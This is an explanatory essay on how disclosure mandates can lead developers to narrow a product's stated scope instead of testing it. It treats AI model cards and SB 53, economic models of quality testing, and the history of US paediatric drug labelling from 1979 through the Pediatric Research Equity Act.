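# Disclosure rules for AI: when developers narrow the stated scope instead of improving safety

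## How a duty to disclose can be met by claiming less

A disclosure mandate is a legal duty to publish specified information about a product, but not to improve it. Nutrition labels on food and fuel-economy figures for cars both come from such mandates. Dranove and Jin (2010), in *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, a review of the economic research, trace the American tradition from the Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906 through the securities law of 1934 to the public inventory of toxic releases that began in 1986. Supporters hope that buyers will choose better with more information, and that sellers will improve their products or leave the market once buyers can compare what they sell.

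Makers can also respond to a disclosure rule by claiming less for their products. Many rules require a maker to publish what its product is for, or which people it tested the product on, and the maker writes that answer itself. If the evidence for some use is weak, the maker can gather more or leave the use out. American drug companies long wrote on labels that a drug's safety in children had not been established, while doctors kept prescribing it to children. AI developers do something similar when they list languages as out of scope for a model that people then use in those languages.

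The stated scope of a product is the set of uses, users, languages and settings that its developer says it designed or tested the product for. Actual use is what people do with the product, within that scope or outside it. In law, the intended use (in EU law, the intended purpose) is the use that the developer declares. This declaration often decides which legal duties apply, so a developer can change its own obligations by rewriting it. The tested population is the groups of people on whom someone measured the product's performance, and it can be much smaller than the population the developer claims to serve.

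People often use products in ways their makers did not declare. Off-label use means using an approved drug or device for a purpose or patient group that its label does not cover. Foreseeable misuse is use outside the declared purpose that the maker could reasonably expect, such as standing on a chair to change a light bulb.

AI developers state the scope of their models and services in several kinds of document. A model card is a short document, published with an AI model, that lists the model's intended uses, excluded uses, test results and limits. An acceptable-use policy is a set of contract terms listing what users may not do with a model or service. SB 53, California's law on the most capable ("frontier") AI models, requires a transparency report when a developer releases such a model.

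### Three ways to comply

A company might sell transcription software that it has tested on adults but that schools also use. A new rule then requires the company to publish the age groups it tested.

The company can record children's speech, measure the error rate, retrain the software where it does badly, and then add children to the document's stated scope. This is earned coverage, a claim to serve a use or group that rests on testing and, where needed, on fixes. Or the company can exclude children and enforce the exclusion by refusing school accounts and shutting the software off when it detects a child's voice. This prevents errors in transcribing children without making the software any better at it. Or the company can add a sentence saying the product is for adults only, and renew the schools' contracts. This is scope narrowing, which means reducing the stated scope while the product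 and its actual use stay much the same.

A developer that enforces an exclusion and one that only narrows its stated scope can write the same sentence in the same document, so readers can't tell them apart from the text. The difference is whether actual use falls after the developer narrows its claim. For the transcription company, that means comparing the number of school accounts, or hours of children's speech, before and after it added the sentence.

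Counting the users a warning turns away is hard. Use can also fall because a competitor arrived, the drop may come late because customers are finishing their contracts, and the developer often holds the only records. A count of users would also miss the good a warning can do without reducing use. Polinsky and Shavell (2010) point out in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* that buyers who know about a risk may take precautions, such as taking a drug only with meals. Similarly, a teacher who learns that nobody tried the software on children might check the transcripts by hand.

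A fall in use also does not mean that anyone is better off. Hospital report cards, which publish death rates and similar results, may lead hospitals and doctors to avoid the sickest patients. Dranove and Jin class this as gaming because it raises reported quality but can leave patients worse off. The hospital really does exclude these patients, and they are the ones harmed.

### What the choice costs a developer

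Money explains much of the choice between testing a use and disclaiming it, as a simple hypothetical calculation shows. A developer that tests pays *T* and keeps some remaining liability *L′*, so testing costs *T* + *L′*. A developer that disclaims the use loses some revenue, *sR*, and keeps whatever liability the disclaimer fails to remove, (1 − *d*)*L*, so disclaiming costs *sR* + (1 − *d*)*L*.

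*T* covers recruiting test subjects, running the study, fixing the faults it finds and launching later than planned. *L* is what the developer expects to pay in judgments, settlements, fines and lawyers' fees over injuries in that use if it does not test, with each weighted by how likely it is. *L′* is the same sum after testing, which stays above zero because no test catches every fault. *R* is the product's revenue, and *s* is the share of it lost because of the disclaimer, for instance when a hospital's purchasing rules require evidence for the use in question. *d* is the share of *L* that the disclaimer removes. It is high where courts accept the disclaimer as an adequate warning, or where the narrower declaration moves the product out of a stricter legal category.

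Let *T* be $4 million, *L* $5 million, *L′* $1 million and *R* $20 million. Testing then costs $5 million. The cost of disclaiming depends on how customers and courts react:

| Cost of disclaiming, in $ million | Disclaimer removes 80% of liability (*d* = 0.8) | Disclaimer removes 10% of liability (*d* = 0.1) |
|--|--|--|
| Developer loses 2% of revenue (*s* = 0.02) | 1.4 | 4.9 |
| Developer loses 10% of revenue (*s* = 0.1) | 3.0 | 6.5 |

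If few customers leave and courts give the disclaimer heavy weight, the developer loses $0.4 million in sales and keeps $1 million in liability, a total of $1.4 million, which is far below the price of testing. If the developer loses a tenth of its revenue and courts mostly disregard the disclaimer, it loses $2 million in sales and keeps $4.5 million in liability, so testing is cheaper. Disclaiming is cheaper in the other two cells. With these figures, it is cheaper whenever *s*, the share of revenue lost, is less than a quarter of *d*, the share of liability the disclaimer removes. If a government left courts as they were, at *d* = 0.8, the disclaimer would have to drive away more than 20% of revenue before testing became cheaper.

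The formula covers only what the developer pays. With *d* at 0.8, the developer's expected liability falls by $4 million, but if people use the product as before, the injuries still happen, and the injured or their insurers bear the $4 million. Lost revenue is also only a rough measure of lost use. A free service can lose users without losing revenue, and a developer can lose a few big institutional contracts while individuals keep using the product as before.

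The "unraveling" argument, which Dranove and Jin trace to 1981 papers by Grossman and by Milgrom, once gave economists reason to expect *s* to be large. The seller with the best product discloses its quality to stand out, the second best then has the same motive, and so on until only the worst stays silent. Buyers who understand this assume that a silent seller has the worst product. By the same reasoning, they would read "not tested on children" as "bad for children", and the seller would lose those sales. But the argument needs strong assumptions: quality lies along one dimension, sellers fully know their own quality, disclosure is free, and buyers draw the right conclusion from silence.

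That last assumption did not hold in a laboratory experiment. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News*, Jin, Luca and Martin gave some subjects private information and had others guess it. The guessers were not sceptical enough about what the informed players withheld. When the experimenters told everyone the truth after each round, behaviour slowly moved towards full disclosure. Buyers of drugs or software seldom get such feedback, because nobody tells them what a missing test would have found. An explicit exclusion is more visible than silence, so the experiment may overstate how easily buyers miss one. It still gives a reason to think that *s* is often small.

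### Why a duty to reveal can discourage testing

The calculation above assumes that testing reliably brings liability down to $1 million. A real developer does not know what a test will show, and many mandates require it to publish whatever it finds. Polinsky and Shavell modeled this problem and predicted that firms test less when the law makes them reveal what they know.

In the model, each firm makes a different product. At the start nobody, including the firm, knows *h*, the harm a buyer should expect from the product. A firm can learn *h* exactly by paying a cost *k*, which differs between firms and which outsiders cannot see, and it can then prove *h* to buyers. Buyers know how harm varies across products but not whether a particular firm has tested, and they buy if the product is worth more to them than its price plus the harm they expect. In the basic version, firms pay nothing for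 injuries. The state can enforce the disclosure mandate because it can find out, at least some of the time, whether a firm has test results.

Write π(*h*) for the firm's profit when buyers believe the harm is *h*. Under mandatory disclosure, testing is worth

E[π(*h*)] − π(E[*h*])

to the firm, the average profit across all possible results minus the profit when buyers know only the average harm. Under voluntary disclosure the firm publishes a result only if it beats what buyers assume about silent firms, a figure written E(*h*|*N*). The value of testing is then the extra profit, π(*h*) − π(E(*h*|*N*)), counted over good results alone and weighted by their probability. Bad results cost the firm nothing beyond the price of the test, because it keeps them in a drawer.

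A made-up example shows how much the value of a test can differ between mandatory and voluntary disclosure. A product is equally likely to be fairly safe or fairly dangerous. The firm earns 64 if buyers know it is safe, 16 if they know it is dangerous, and 36 if they know only the average. Under the mandate, a firm that tests earns 64 or 16, which averages 40, so the test is worth 4. If the firm may hide a bad result and still earn 36 by staying silent, it earns an average of 50 by testing, so the test is worth 14. Buyers will grow suspicious of silent firms and pay them less, including those that never tested, so not testing also becomes less profitable. If half of all firms test, a silent firm earns about 28 and the test is worth about 18. If the test costs 10, a firm would run it under voluntary disclosure but not under the mandate.

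Under the mandate, buyers assume that a firm that publishes no test results has none, since it would have had to publish any it had. They therefore assume that its product is of average harm. The sentence "safety in this group has not been established" works in much the same way, because it makes not knowing acceptable. One of the model's footnotes limits the effect. If firms have private hunches about their own products before any testing, buyers should infer from a decision not to test that the product is worse than average.

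Mandates still have advantages in the model. Buyers see every result that exists, including the bad ones, and they stop being too suspicious of firms that have no results to disclose. Voluntary disclosure leads to more testing, and so to more good news. Polinsky and Shavell prove that either approach can be better for society, but acknowledge that they found no simple rule for when each one is.

The idea is older than their paper. Matthews and Postlewaite's *The Economics of Quality Testing and Disclosure* (1984, published in a journal in 1985) studied a starker choice. Escudé's *Covert learning and disclosure* (2023) describes it as a choice between a test that reveals everything, with proof, and a test that reveals nothing. Later economists disagree about whether testing in that model is free. Polinsky and Shavell say it is, whereas Dranove and Jin present the result as one about costly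 testing, and give the example of a drug company that limits its studies of side effects because it would have to publish all the findings. If testing was free, the result is more striking, because only the duty to publish could have deterred the seller from testing.

*Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale* (Shavell 1994), an earlier paper by one of the model's two authors, gives a reason to think that less testing is not always a loss. It found that voluntary disclosure gives people more incentive to gather information than is good for society, and that mandatory disclosure is desirable for sellers. Some information only lets its owner learn sooner what everyone would have learned anyway, and money spent on getting it is wasted. A later reply, *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law*, accepts that a mandate gives the best outcome when buyer and seller start out equally ignorant,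 but shows that it no longer does when the seller already knows more than the buyer. Developers who have watched their own product in use will usually know more than the buyer.

The bigger problem for studying scope narrowing is that the model leaves out repairs and partial testing. Test results help buyers decide whether to buy, but the firm never uses them to repair its product. (When Polinsky and Shavell add a choice of how carefully to manufacture, the firm makes that choice before learning *h*.) Harm is also a single number, so the model cannot represent a firm that tests its product on adults but not on children.

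Later models let the seller choose what to find out. In Escudé's version, an informed party, the sender, wants to make a good impression on an audience. It can study the question freely and in secret, but there are limits on how far it can misreport. So long as the sender can prove at least some good news, the audience ends up learning everything the sender learned. The sender gains nothing by lying, but still shapes the audience's view by choosing not to learn about certain matters. A developer fits that description well if its documents are accurate throughout but have nothing to report on the awkward uses. Escudé also finds that the audience is best served when only conclusive evidence counts, because a sender who gets no credit for partial evidence has reason to learn the whole truth.

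In *Test Design and Minimum Standards*, DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2019) study sellers who choose their own test from a menu. Any test may produce no usable result, and buyers cannot check whether this happened, so a seller who fails can pretend that it did. These sellers tend to choose simple pass/fail tests that are too easy to pass, and prices reflect quality better when a regulator sets a minimum standard. Earned coverage therefore depends on who chose the test as well as on whether the product was tested.

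Whether liability changes these results depends on its form. Under a negligence rule, where a firm pays only if it took too little care, Polinsky and Shavell find that firms take enough care to escape liability, so the earlier results still hold. Under strict liability, where the firm pays for harm however careful it was, buyers can count on compensation and stop caring about the risk, so it makes no difference whether disclosure is mandatory. The model does not include disclaimers. In the cost comparison, if no disclaimer could displace strict liability, *d* would be zero and disclaiming would cost $5.4 million even with only 2% of revenue lost, slightly more than the $5 million cost of testing.

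### Why records open to courts could encourage it

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, expect disclosure duties to improve safety. They distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with AI systems, from process regulation, which governs how they do it. They argue that ignorance about AI risks is a reason to adopt process rules now. Most of the 15 measures they propose are duties to document something: intended uses, internal risk assessments, outside assessments, plans for reducing risk, and security.

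Casper and colleagues base their case on discovery, the stage of a lawsuit at which each side can demand the other's documents. A developer that must document its risks and precautions, and knows that the public and the courts may read the result, has a reason to take good precautions. They call this the 7D effect, short for "Duty to Due Diligence from Discoverable Documentation of Dangerous Deeds". They would also let courts compare a defendant's documents with those of its peers, so a developer with thin records would look bad if its competitors kept thorough ones.

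Casper and colleagues argue that without such a duty, firms learn from the same discovery process to write nothing down. They quote a legal guide warning companies that if an engineer emails a supervisor about a possible defect, the email may surface at trial. They also cite *Grimshaw v. Ford*, a 1981 decision, as a case in which internal messages about a risk counted against a company. These examples are decent evidence that firms suppress records when they are free to, but weaker evidence that compulsory records improve conduct. Casper and colleagues support that second claim with reasoning but no measurements.

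Open records can lower *d* in the cost comparison, because a court that sees a competitor's tests may give little weight to a bare disclaimer. But test records also show what the developer knew, which can raise *L′*. Suppose the courts disregard most of the disclaimer and the developer loses a tenth of its revenue, so that disclaiming costs $6.5 million. If the developer's own test files raise *L′* from $1 million to $3 million, testing costs $7 million and disclaiming is again cheaper. Heavier penalties for hiding results do not necessarily help. Dye (2017) found in *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* that a seller who faces higher damages for withholding an estimate, or a higher chance of detection, discloses it less often. This is probably because buyers who expect compensation will pay more to a seller who keeps quiet.

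Worry about liability has led some AI specialists to propose safe harbours, which are legal protections for firms that disclose. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a report on a technical workshop, records participants' suggestion that these could improve the incentive to disclose. A safe harbour would lower *L′*, but that would not be enough where disclaimers work well. Even if *L′* were zero, testing would cost the developer $4 million, while disclaiming would cost $1.4 million.

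The two predictions concern different duties, so they conflict less than they seem to. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, firms must disclose what they know but don't have to investigate. Casper and colleagues would require developers to carry out risk assessments. Polinsky and Shavell accept that if a government could perfectly control how much firms investigate, it should also make them disclose what they find. But they doubt that regulators know enough to control investigation well. In their example, American bicycle manufacturers must test brakes for a rider of 150 pounds but have no duty to test for anyone heavier.

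When a developer chooses the stated scope of its system, narrowing that scope also narrows its duty to assess risks, because the assessment might leave out any use the developer has declared out of bounds. Casper and colleagues list one measure that would expose this, a duty to monitor and report how people use a system after release. When they compared Brazil, Canada, China, the EU, South Korea, the UK and the United States in February 2025, they credited only the EU with such a duty, and found that none of the seven let courts compare one developer's documents with another's.

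## US drug labels for children since 1979

A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States tells the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) which disease the drug treats and in which patients. The FDA weighs the evidence for that use and approves a label, a document written mainly for doctors. The company may advertise only the uses on the label, but doctors may prescribe the drug to almost anyone. A company that tests a drug only on adults therefore cannot advertise it for children, but still earns money when doctors prescribe it to them.

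*FDA's Authority to Ensure That Drugs Prescribed to Children Are Safe* (Thaul 2012), a report written for Congress, describes most prescriptions for children as off-label. Since 1979, FDA and Congress have tried to get the missing information about children's use onto labels, first by telling firms what to disclose and later by paying for studies and requiring them.

### The "Pediatric use" heading

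In 1979 the FDA added a "Pediatric use" subsection to drug labels. Firms had to base any recommendation for children on well-controlled studies in children, unless the FDA waived that requirement. A firm that could not establish a drug's safety and effectiveness in children had to say so on the label, but it did not have to run a study.

FDA had hoped the new heading would encourage firms to fill it with useful information. FDA's *Specific Requirements on Content and Format of Labeling for Human Prescription Drugs* (1994), the rule that revised the subsection, reports that most labels still lacked adequate information about children. It cites an informal 1990 survey by the American Academy of Pediatrics, which looked at the label of every drug with a new active ingredient approved between 1984 and 1989 and found that 80% had no information on use in children.

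Some of those drugs would not have been useful to children anyway. In its 1997 proposal for a stricter rule, *Regulations Requiring Manufacturers to Assess the Safety and Effectiveness of New Drugs*, FDA estimated that as many as 42% of the drugs useful to children might have had some paediatric information, which would still leave most of them with none.

FDA thought part of the problem was that firms misunderstood the 1979 rule. They seemed to believe they always needed full trials in children, which are hard to run, but the rule allowed other evidence under a waiver. However, it did not say clearly when FDA would grant a waiver, and firms seldom used one. A commenter on the 1994 rule offered the simpler explanation that no regulation required the trials and firms had no financial reason to run them.

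### What firms filed after the 1994 rule

The 1994 rule was meant to clear up the misunderstanding. Firms could rely on trials in adults if the disease and the drug's effects were similar enough in children, usually with some extra data on children's dosing and safety. Firms had until 13 December 1996 to review their existing data. A firm whose data were good enough had to file a supplement, which is an application to change the label of an approved drug. If the evidence did not support use in children of any age, the label had to include the sentence "Safety and effectiveness in pediatric patients have not been established." A similar sentence covered drugs with evidence for some ages but not others.

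A firm that found its data inadequate did not have to collect more or tell FDA its conclusion. One commenter warned that the standard sentence might discourage firms from developing better information, and asked FDA to require safety testing. FDA answered that such a requirement was beyond the scope of the rule, but said it already had the power to require studies in some cases.

The results appear in the final version of the stricter rule, FDA's *Regulations Requiring Manufacturers to Assess the Safety and Effectiveness of New Drugs* (1998). Firms filed supplements for about 430 of the thousands of drugs and biological products on the market. More than half of the supplements only asked to add the standard sentence. About 65 gave adequate information for all relevant age groups, and about 35 more did so for some. Others proposed small wording changes or contained large amounts of unanalysed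 data.

If a firm had no good data, the sentence was accurate and the rule required it, so adding it was not a sign of bad faith. Some of these labels had probably said nothing about children before, so the firms were admitting a gap more than withdrawing a claim. Still, the rule had produced only about 100 substantially better labels, and the cheapest way for firms with no data on file to comply was to add the sentence.

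Asking firms to run studies did not work much better. FDA counted 64 paediatric studies that it had requested or firms had promised when it approved new drugs between 1991 and 1996. By late 1998 these had led to 11 additions to labels. The more recent studies had had little time to finish, but the 27 from 1991 to 1993 had produced three additions after at least five years. Meanwhile, the share of new, potentially useful drugs that had some paediatric information at approval fell from 56% in 1991 to 37% in 1996 and 33% in 1997. These percentages cover at most a few dozen drugs a year, so the decline could be partly chance, but they show no improvement.

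Drug companies disagreed. Two commenters counted 14 new drugs from 1996 with paediatric studies planned or under way, and took this as proof that firms did not need a new requirement. FDA had good reason to doubt that, because few of the earlier promises to do such studies had led to paediatric information on a label.

### What doctors prescribed

For its 1997 proposal, the FDA used 1994 market research data to find the ten drugs that doctors most often prescribed to children outside hospitals without adequate label information for the child's age. Together, these drugs accounted for more than 5 million such prescriptions in a year.

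| Drug | Prescribed for | Ages without adequate information | Prescriptions in 1994 |
|--|--|--|--|
| Albuterol solution | Asthma | Under 12 | 1,626,000 |
| Phenergan | Allergic reactions | Under 2 | 663,000 |
| Ampicillin injections | Infections | Under 12 | 639,000 |
| Auralgan ear drops | Ear pain | Under 16 | 600,000 |
| Intal | Asthma | Under 2 (solution) or under 5 (aerosol) | 508,000 |
| Prozac | Depression, obsessive compulsive disorder | Under 16 | 349,000 |
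| Lotrisone cream | Skin infections | Under 12 | 325,000 |
| Zoloft | Depression | Under 16 | 248,000 |
| Ritalin | Attention deficit disorders, narcolepsy | Under 6 | 226,000 |
| Alupent | Asthma | Under 6 | 184,000 |

The Prozac figure includes 3,000 prescriptions for babies under one.

These figures are estimates from a survey of about 2,900 doctors. The research firm counted how often the doctors mentioned each drug for each age group, then scaled the counts up to the whole country. The makers of Auralgan and Ritalin disputed the estimates for their drugs. Even if those two estimates were far off, the total would still be in the millions of prescriptions.

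FDA told the makers of all ten drugs how widely children were taking them and asked for a response under the 1994 rule. By the end of 1998, only one of the ten had adequate information for the age group in question. FDA had scheduled meetings with Ritalin's maker about the drug's use in children, but the maker asked to cancel them.

Doctors who treated very sick children often had little choice but to prescribe drugs that had not been studied in children. One commenter on the 1998 rule sent the FDA a survey of 4,898 children with end-stage kidney disease. Of these, 91% were taking cyclosporine and 84% azathioprine, two drugs that suppress the immune system. According to the commenter, nobody had studied either drug in children.

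The 1994 figures show that children took these drugs despite the gaps in the labels. The figures are a single snapshot from before the deadline for supplements, so they cannot show whether prescribing fell when a label gained the standard sentence. But the American Psychiatric Association told FDA that doctors underused most psychiatric drugs in children because the labels gave no guidance and doctors feared giving too much. Other doctors chose older, less effective drugs with better information. A commenter on the 1994 rule complained that insurers sometimes refused to pay for children's cancer treatment when the drug had no labelled use in children. So firms probably lost some sales because of the missing information, but children could lose out whether or not they got the drug.

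### What testing could find

The dangers of guessing children's doses had been clear since the 1950s, when doctors gave newborns the antibiotic chloramphenicol. The babies' livers were too immature to clear the drug, so it built up to toxic levels. FDA cites a first report of 5 deaths and a later one of 18. A drug industry association objected that examples like this were out of date and doctors now knew a safe dose for newborns. FDA replied that finding that dose earlier could have saved many babies, and that most of its other examples came from the 1980s and 1990s.

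An adult dose scaled down by weight can be too high or too low for a child. The same dose per kilogram of the painkiller fentanyl gives newborns two to three times the blood concentration that it gives adults. According to Thaul, later research found that children under five need higher doses of gabapentin, a drug for seizures, than adults do. It also found that adolescents need higher doses of fluvoxamine, a drug for obsessive compulsive disorder, than adults do, while girls aged 8 to 11 need lower doses.

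Lotrisone, one of the ten drugs on FDA's list, is also among Thaul's examples. Research found that the steroid in it can suppress the body's own hormone production, and the advice is now not to use it in children under 12. Doctors can now read about this specific danger, whereas before they were told only that the information for this age group was inadequate.

### Why firms had not tested

According to Thaul, the market for a drug's use in children is usually small. Young children cannot swallow tablets, so a firm may have to develop a liquid version. Research on children must meet extra ethical requirements, and many parents do not want their child in an experiment. If a child is injured, compensation may have to cover a lifetime, including a full career of lost earnings.

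Worry about lawsuits could even stop firms from using the evidence they had. One commenter on the 1994 rule wanted firms to be free not to claim a paediatric use even when the data supported it. The commenter feared that tests in adults might not be a good enough defence in court if a child was injured. FDA replied that firms should base the decision on clinical data, not on "a vague concern about liability".

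That reply did not address the incentive. A firm that expects a paediatric claim to bring more lawsuits than a disclaimer may not file for the claim even if it has good data. The comment is evidence that the industry feared this, but not that the courts had given it reason to.

### Paying for studies

In 1997 Congress offered six more months of market exclusivity for a drug if its maker carried out paediatric studies that FDA had requested. During those months, FDA would not approve a generic copy. Congress renewed the offer in 2002 in the Best Pharmaceuticals for Children Act.

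The reward addresses the complaint about small markets because it depends on the drug's total sales, including sales to adults. A firm could earn a large sum by studying a drug that few children would take. It could also earn the six months of exclusivity when a study failed to show that the drug worked in children. This helps counter the problem in Polinsky and Shavell's model, in which the prospect of having to publish a bad result discourages firms from testing.

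Thaul describes a 2007 study of drugs whose makers responded to FDA's requests and received exclusivity in 2002–2004. The median gain after costs was $134.3 million, with results ranging from a loss of $9 million to a gain of more than half a billion dollars. In the earlier hypothetical cost comparison, any reward above $3.6 million would have made testing cheaper than disclaiming in every case. Real costs varied from drug to drug, but a median gain of that size suggests that many firms would have done the studies for a smaller reward.

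Public and private insurers bear much of the cost because they pay the higher brand-name price for another six months. Better information may later save them some money by preventing useless or harmful treatment. The $134.3 million is the firm's gain, so Congress cannot judge from it whether the programme is worth the cost to everyone else.

In 1998, FDA welcomed the six-month extension of patents or exclusivity for firms that studied their drugs in children, but listed the drugs and children it would miss. Many older drugs did not qualify because they had no patent or exclusivity left to extend, and neither did most antibiotics and biological products. Firms would probably study their best sellers first and avoid the youngest children, who are the hardest to study and often need a special formulation. A firm could also get the extension for an inconclusive study and leave the results off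 the label.

Congress later dealt with some of these points. The 2002 Act set up a fund for studies of off-patent drugs and authorised $200 million for its first year. By the time of Thaul's report, a firm had to get any appropriate label changes approved before it received exclusivity, and the label had to include the study results even if they were negative or inconclusive.

The label changes that followed contained a good deal of bad news. FDA's *Annual Pediatric Labeling Changes Summary Through 2021* sorts the changes made under the exclusivity law by type. The yearly figures from 2007 to 2021 add up to 77 changes, and 39 of them record that safety and effectiveness in children were not established. Another 32 extended the drug's use to new age groups, 20 added safety information and one adjusted a dose. (Some changes belong to more than one type.)

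About half of these changes added much the same sentence that firms had put on labels in the 1990s, but now after a study. A doctor who sees "not established" has to read on to find out whether the drug failed in a trial, the trial was inconclusive or there was no trial. If the drugs that nobody had studied were anything like these, the older disclaimers hid the difference between drugs that were helping children and drugs that were exposing them to side effects for no proven benefit.

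### The 1998 rule and the lawsuit against it

FDA issued its 1998 rule, often called the Pediatric Rule, before it knew how well the reward would work. The rule required firms to study every new drug in children, along with new uses and dosage forms of existing drugs, unless FDA granted a waiver. A firm could get a waiver if its drug offered children no meaningful benefit over existing treatments and few children were likely to take it. FDA set the threshold at about 50,000 children with the disease. A firm could also get a waiver if the studies were impractical or the drug was likely to be unsafe or ineffective in children. If there was good reason, FDA could let a firm do the studies after approval so that adults did not have to wait for the drug. In compelling circumstances, FDA could also order studies of drugs already on sale.

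Several drug companies said that FDA should give the 1994 rule and the new reward more time. This was reasonable for the reward, which was about a year old, because FDA's figures on new drugs ended in 1997, too early to show its effect. But companies had already submitted their supplements under the 1994 rule, and the reward excluded whole classes of drugs by design.

The 1998 rule left firms some control over its scope. FDA required studies only for the uses a firm claimed, even if many children took the drug for something else. A firm selling an arthritis drug for adults might have to study children with arthritis, but not children who took the drug for another disease. The rule also exempted orphan drugs (those for rare diseases) that were not yet approved, because extra costs could discourage firms from developing them.

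The Association of American Physicians and Surgeons and two advocacy groups, the Competitive Enterprise Institute and Consumer Alert, sued to challenge the rule in December 2000. The drug industry had generally accepted it, according to the University of Houston Law Center's *Federal Court Invalidates the FDA Pediatric Rule*.

The case depended partly on whether a label can suggest a use that it disclaims. By law, a firm must show that its drug is safe under the conditions "prescribed, recommended, or suggested" in its labelling. FDA argued that doctors gave adult drugs to children so routinely that the labels suggested this use, even when they expressly disclaimed it. The challengers pointed out that FDA's own regulations required firms to print the disclaimer. On 17 October 2002, federal judge Kennedy agreed with the challengers and struck the rule down (*FDA Does Not Have The Authority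 to Require Pediatric Testing of Drugs*, 2002).

Judge Kennedy held that a label does not suggest a use if it never mentions that use or specifically disclaims it. He reasoned that FDA's reading would let the agency regulate every common off-label use, which Congress had never intended. The opinion quotes a 1992 speech by David Kessler, then the head of FDA, who conceded that the agency was "stuck" if a firm applied for approval only in adults.

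FDA's stronger argument relied on the legal rule that a label is misleading if it leaves out important facts about customary use. FDA had extensive evidence that children customarily took some of these drugs, and Judge Kennedy called the question close. But new drugs have no customary use yet, and he doubted that FDA's power over labels let it order new studies. Congress had also just renewed its reward for voluntary studies, which he found incompatible with making studies compulsory.

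The decision let a firm limit the FDA's power by limiting the firm's own claims. Only Congress could change that. In December 2002, the Bush administration announced that it would support a law to do so, according to KFF Health News' *Bush Administration Says It Will Support Legislation to Enforce Pediatric Testing Rule*.

### The duty to test since 2003

The Pediatric Research Equity Act of 2003 gave FDA the authority that the court had said it lacked. A firm that applies for approval of a new active ingredient, use, dosage form, dosing schedule or way of taking a drug must assess it in children of all relevant ages. As under the 1998 rule, FDA can postpone or waive the studies, and it can accept evidence from adults if the disease and the drug's effects are similar enough in children. Since 2007, labels have had to include the studies' results. The Act covers only drugs and biological products,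 so it does not apply to AI medical devices, including those that nobody has tested on children.

FDA says that more than 80% of approved drugs had no paediatric information before the first reward in 1997. It has since reported new paediatric information for 1,000 drugs and biological products. The number of products is probably lower, because the count in FDA's *Pediatric Labeling Changes* includes every change, and one product may have several. For example, a label might change after a study of older children and again years later after a study of younger ones.

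McGonigle, Naci and colleagues (2025), in *Pediatric studies and labeling additions required by the U.S. FDA*, examined how well firms met their paediatric obligations. FDA approved 552 new drugs between 2011 and 2023, and required paediatric studies after approval for 179 of them. The researchers excluded 13 drugs that firms later discontinued, and followed 338 required studies of the other 166 until the end of 2024.

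By then 222 of the studies were due. Firms had completed 55% of them, and 24% by the original deadline. More than half of the studies had received extra time, through an extension or a replacement study with a later date. The average delay was 2.9 years. The researchers estimate that firms should have completed 92% of the studies within ten years of a drug's approval, but completed about 60%.

These studies covered 117 drugs, and 64 of them had new paediatric information on the label by the end of 2024. In 45 cases FDA had approved the drug for children for the first time, and in 12 it had widened the approved age range. The other seven labels recorded a lack of safety or effectiveness in children. First approvals took 5.7 years on average to reach the label, while the negative findings took 8.3 years. There were only seven negative findings, and public records do not explain why they took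 longer, but firms have a commercial reason to hurry when a study will bring them a new approval.

Because of the delays, doctors rely on guesswork for years after a drug goes on sale. The delays can also make the studies harder to finish. McGonigle and colleagues point out that families and doctors may not want to join a randomised trial when the child can get the drug without one. This is a reason to start the studies before approval where that is safe.

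The FDA has often been lenient. It grants about 70% of requests for more time, and its public explanations are vague. It can also drop a requirement. When it approved rolapitant in 2015 for adults with nausea from chemotherapy, it required two paediatric studies. It revised the requirements in 2019 and dropped them in 2020 without replacing them. There may have been a good scientific reason, but the FDA did not give one, so a doctor treating a child with the same symptoms cannot learn what it was.

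For most of the Act's history, FDA could not fine a firm that ignored it. The agency could send a public letter, and its table of these letters had 195 entries in 2026 (PharmaNow, *FDA publishes 195-entry PREA non-compliance letter table*). It could also ask a court for an injunction or seize the product, but these were drastic ways to get a study done in children because they could take a useful drug away from adults. FDA Law Blog's *The Dark Side of PREA* (2026) reports that Congress changed the penalties in a law enacted on 3 February 2026. According to MichBio's *Give Kids a Chance*, the new provision authorises enforcement against firms that miss their obligations and have not shown due diligence. McGonigle and colleagues' figures end before the change, so they cannot show whether firms have sped up since.

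### The children and uses still missing

Only 62 of the 338 studies that FDA required, or 18%, included babies under a month old, while 79% included adolescents. Some of the difference is reasonable, because many drugs treat conditions that newborns do not have. The researchers found no evidence that a required study's chance of completion depended on the children's age, which suggests the gap arises earlier, when firms and FDA decide whom to study.

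The Act also kept the old rule that FDA can require studies only for the uses it approves. Orphan uses are exempt, except for certain cancer drugs that target molecules relevant to childhood cancers. FDA found that a third of orphan drugs lack full pediatric labeling (Pink Sheet, *Full Pediatric Labeling Is Lacking For One Third Of Orphan Drugs*). A firm can no longer avoid testing a drug in children just by seeking approval for adults, but it still chooses which diseases to seek approval for. Under the exclusivity programme, FDA can also request studies of other uses, but the firm can decline.

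Better labels do not necessarily mean less off-label prescribing. McGonigle and colleagues still describe it as common across many diseases and kinds of care, though they tracked studies and labels, not prescriptions. A study can turn an off-label use into an approved one without changing how many children take the drug, but those children still benefit if their doctors now know the right dose.

### How far the rules answered the firms' reasons

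Exclusivity largely resolved the objection about money for drugs that sold well and still had some protection left. The public fund and the duty to test matter most for drugs with neither, because exclusivity did little for them. Making a liquid version is still difficult, but a firm can avoid that part of the duty if it shows that reasonable attempts have failed.

The ethical objection had some force, and FDA responded by asking for fewer and later trials. If a disease is similar enough in adults and children, firms can use adult data to show that a drug works and need only study dosing and safety in children. An ethics board must approve each study. For most drugs, FDA expected studies in children to wait for early results from controlled trials in adults, though they could start sooner for life-threatening diseases without good treatments. Children left out of trials still faced risks,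 because doctors then had to learn about doses and side effects during ordinary treatment.

Neither exclusivity nor the duty to test removed the worry about liability. One commenter on the 1998 rule asked for legal protection for firms, researchers and others involved in paediatric studies. Other commenters predicted a wave of lawsuits. FDA answered that they had given no evidence linking paediatric testing to litigation, and that a significant minority of manufacturers already tested their drugs in children without any sign of such a link. This answer suggests the fear was exaggerated, but it does not show how courts would treat a firm that had tested a drug in children compared with one that had only printed the disclaimer. Exclusivity could make the risk worth taking, and after 2003 many firms had to run the studies whether or not they feared lawsuits.

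## Two food-labelling rules with opposite results: sesame and trans fat

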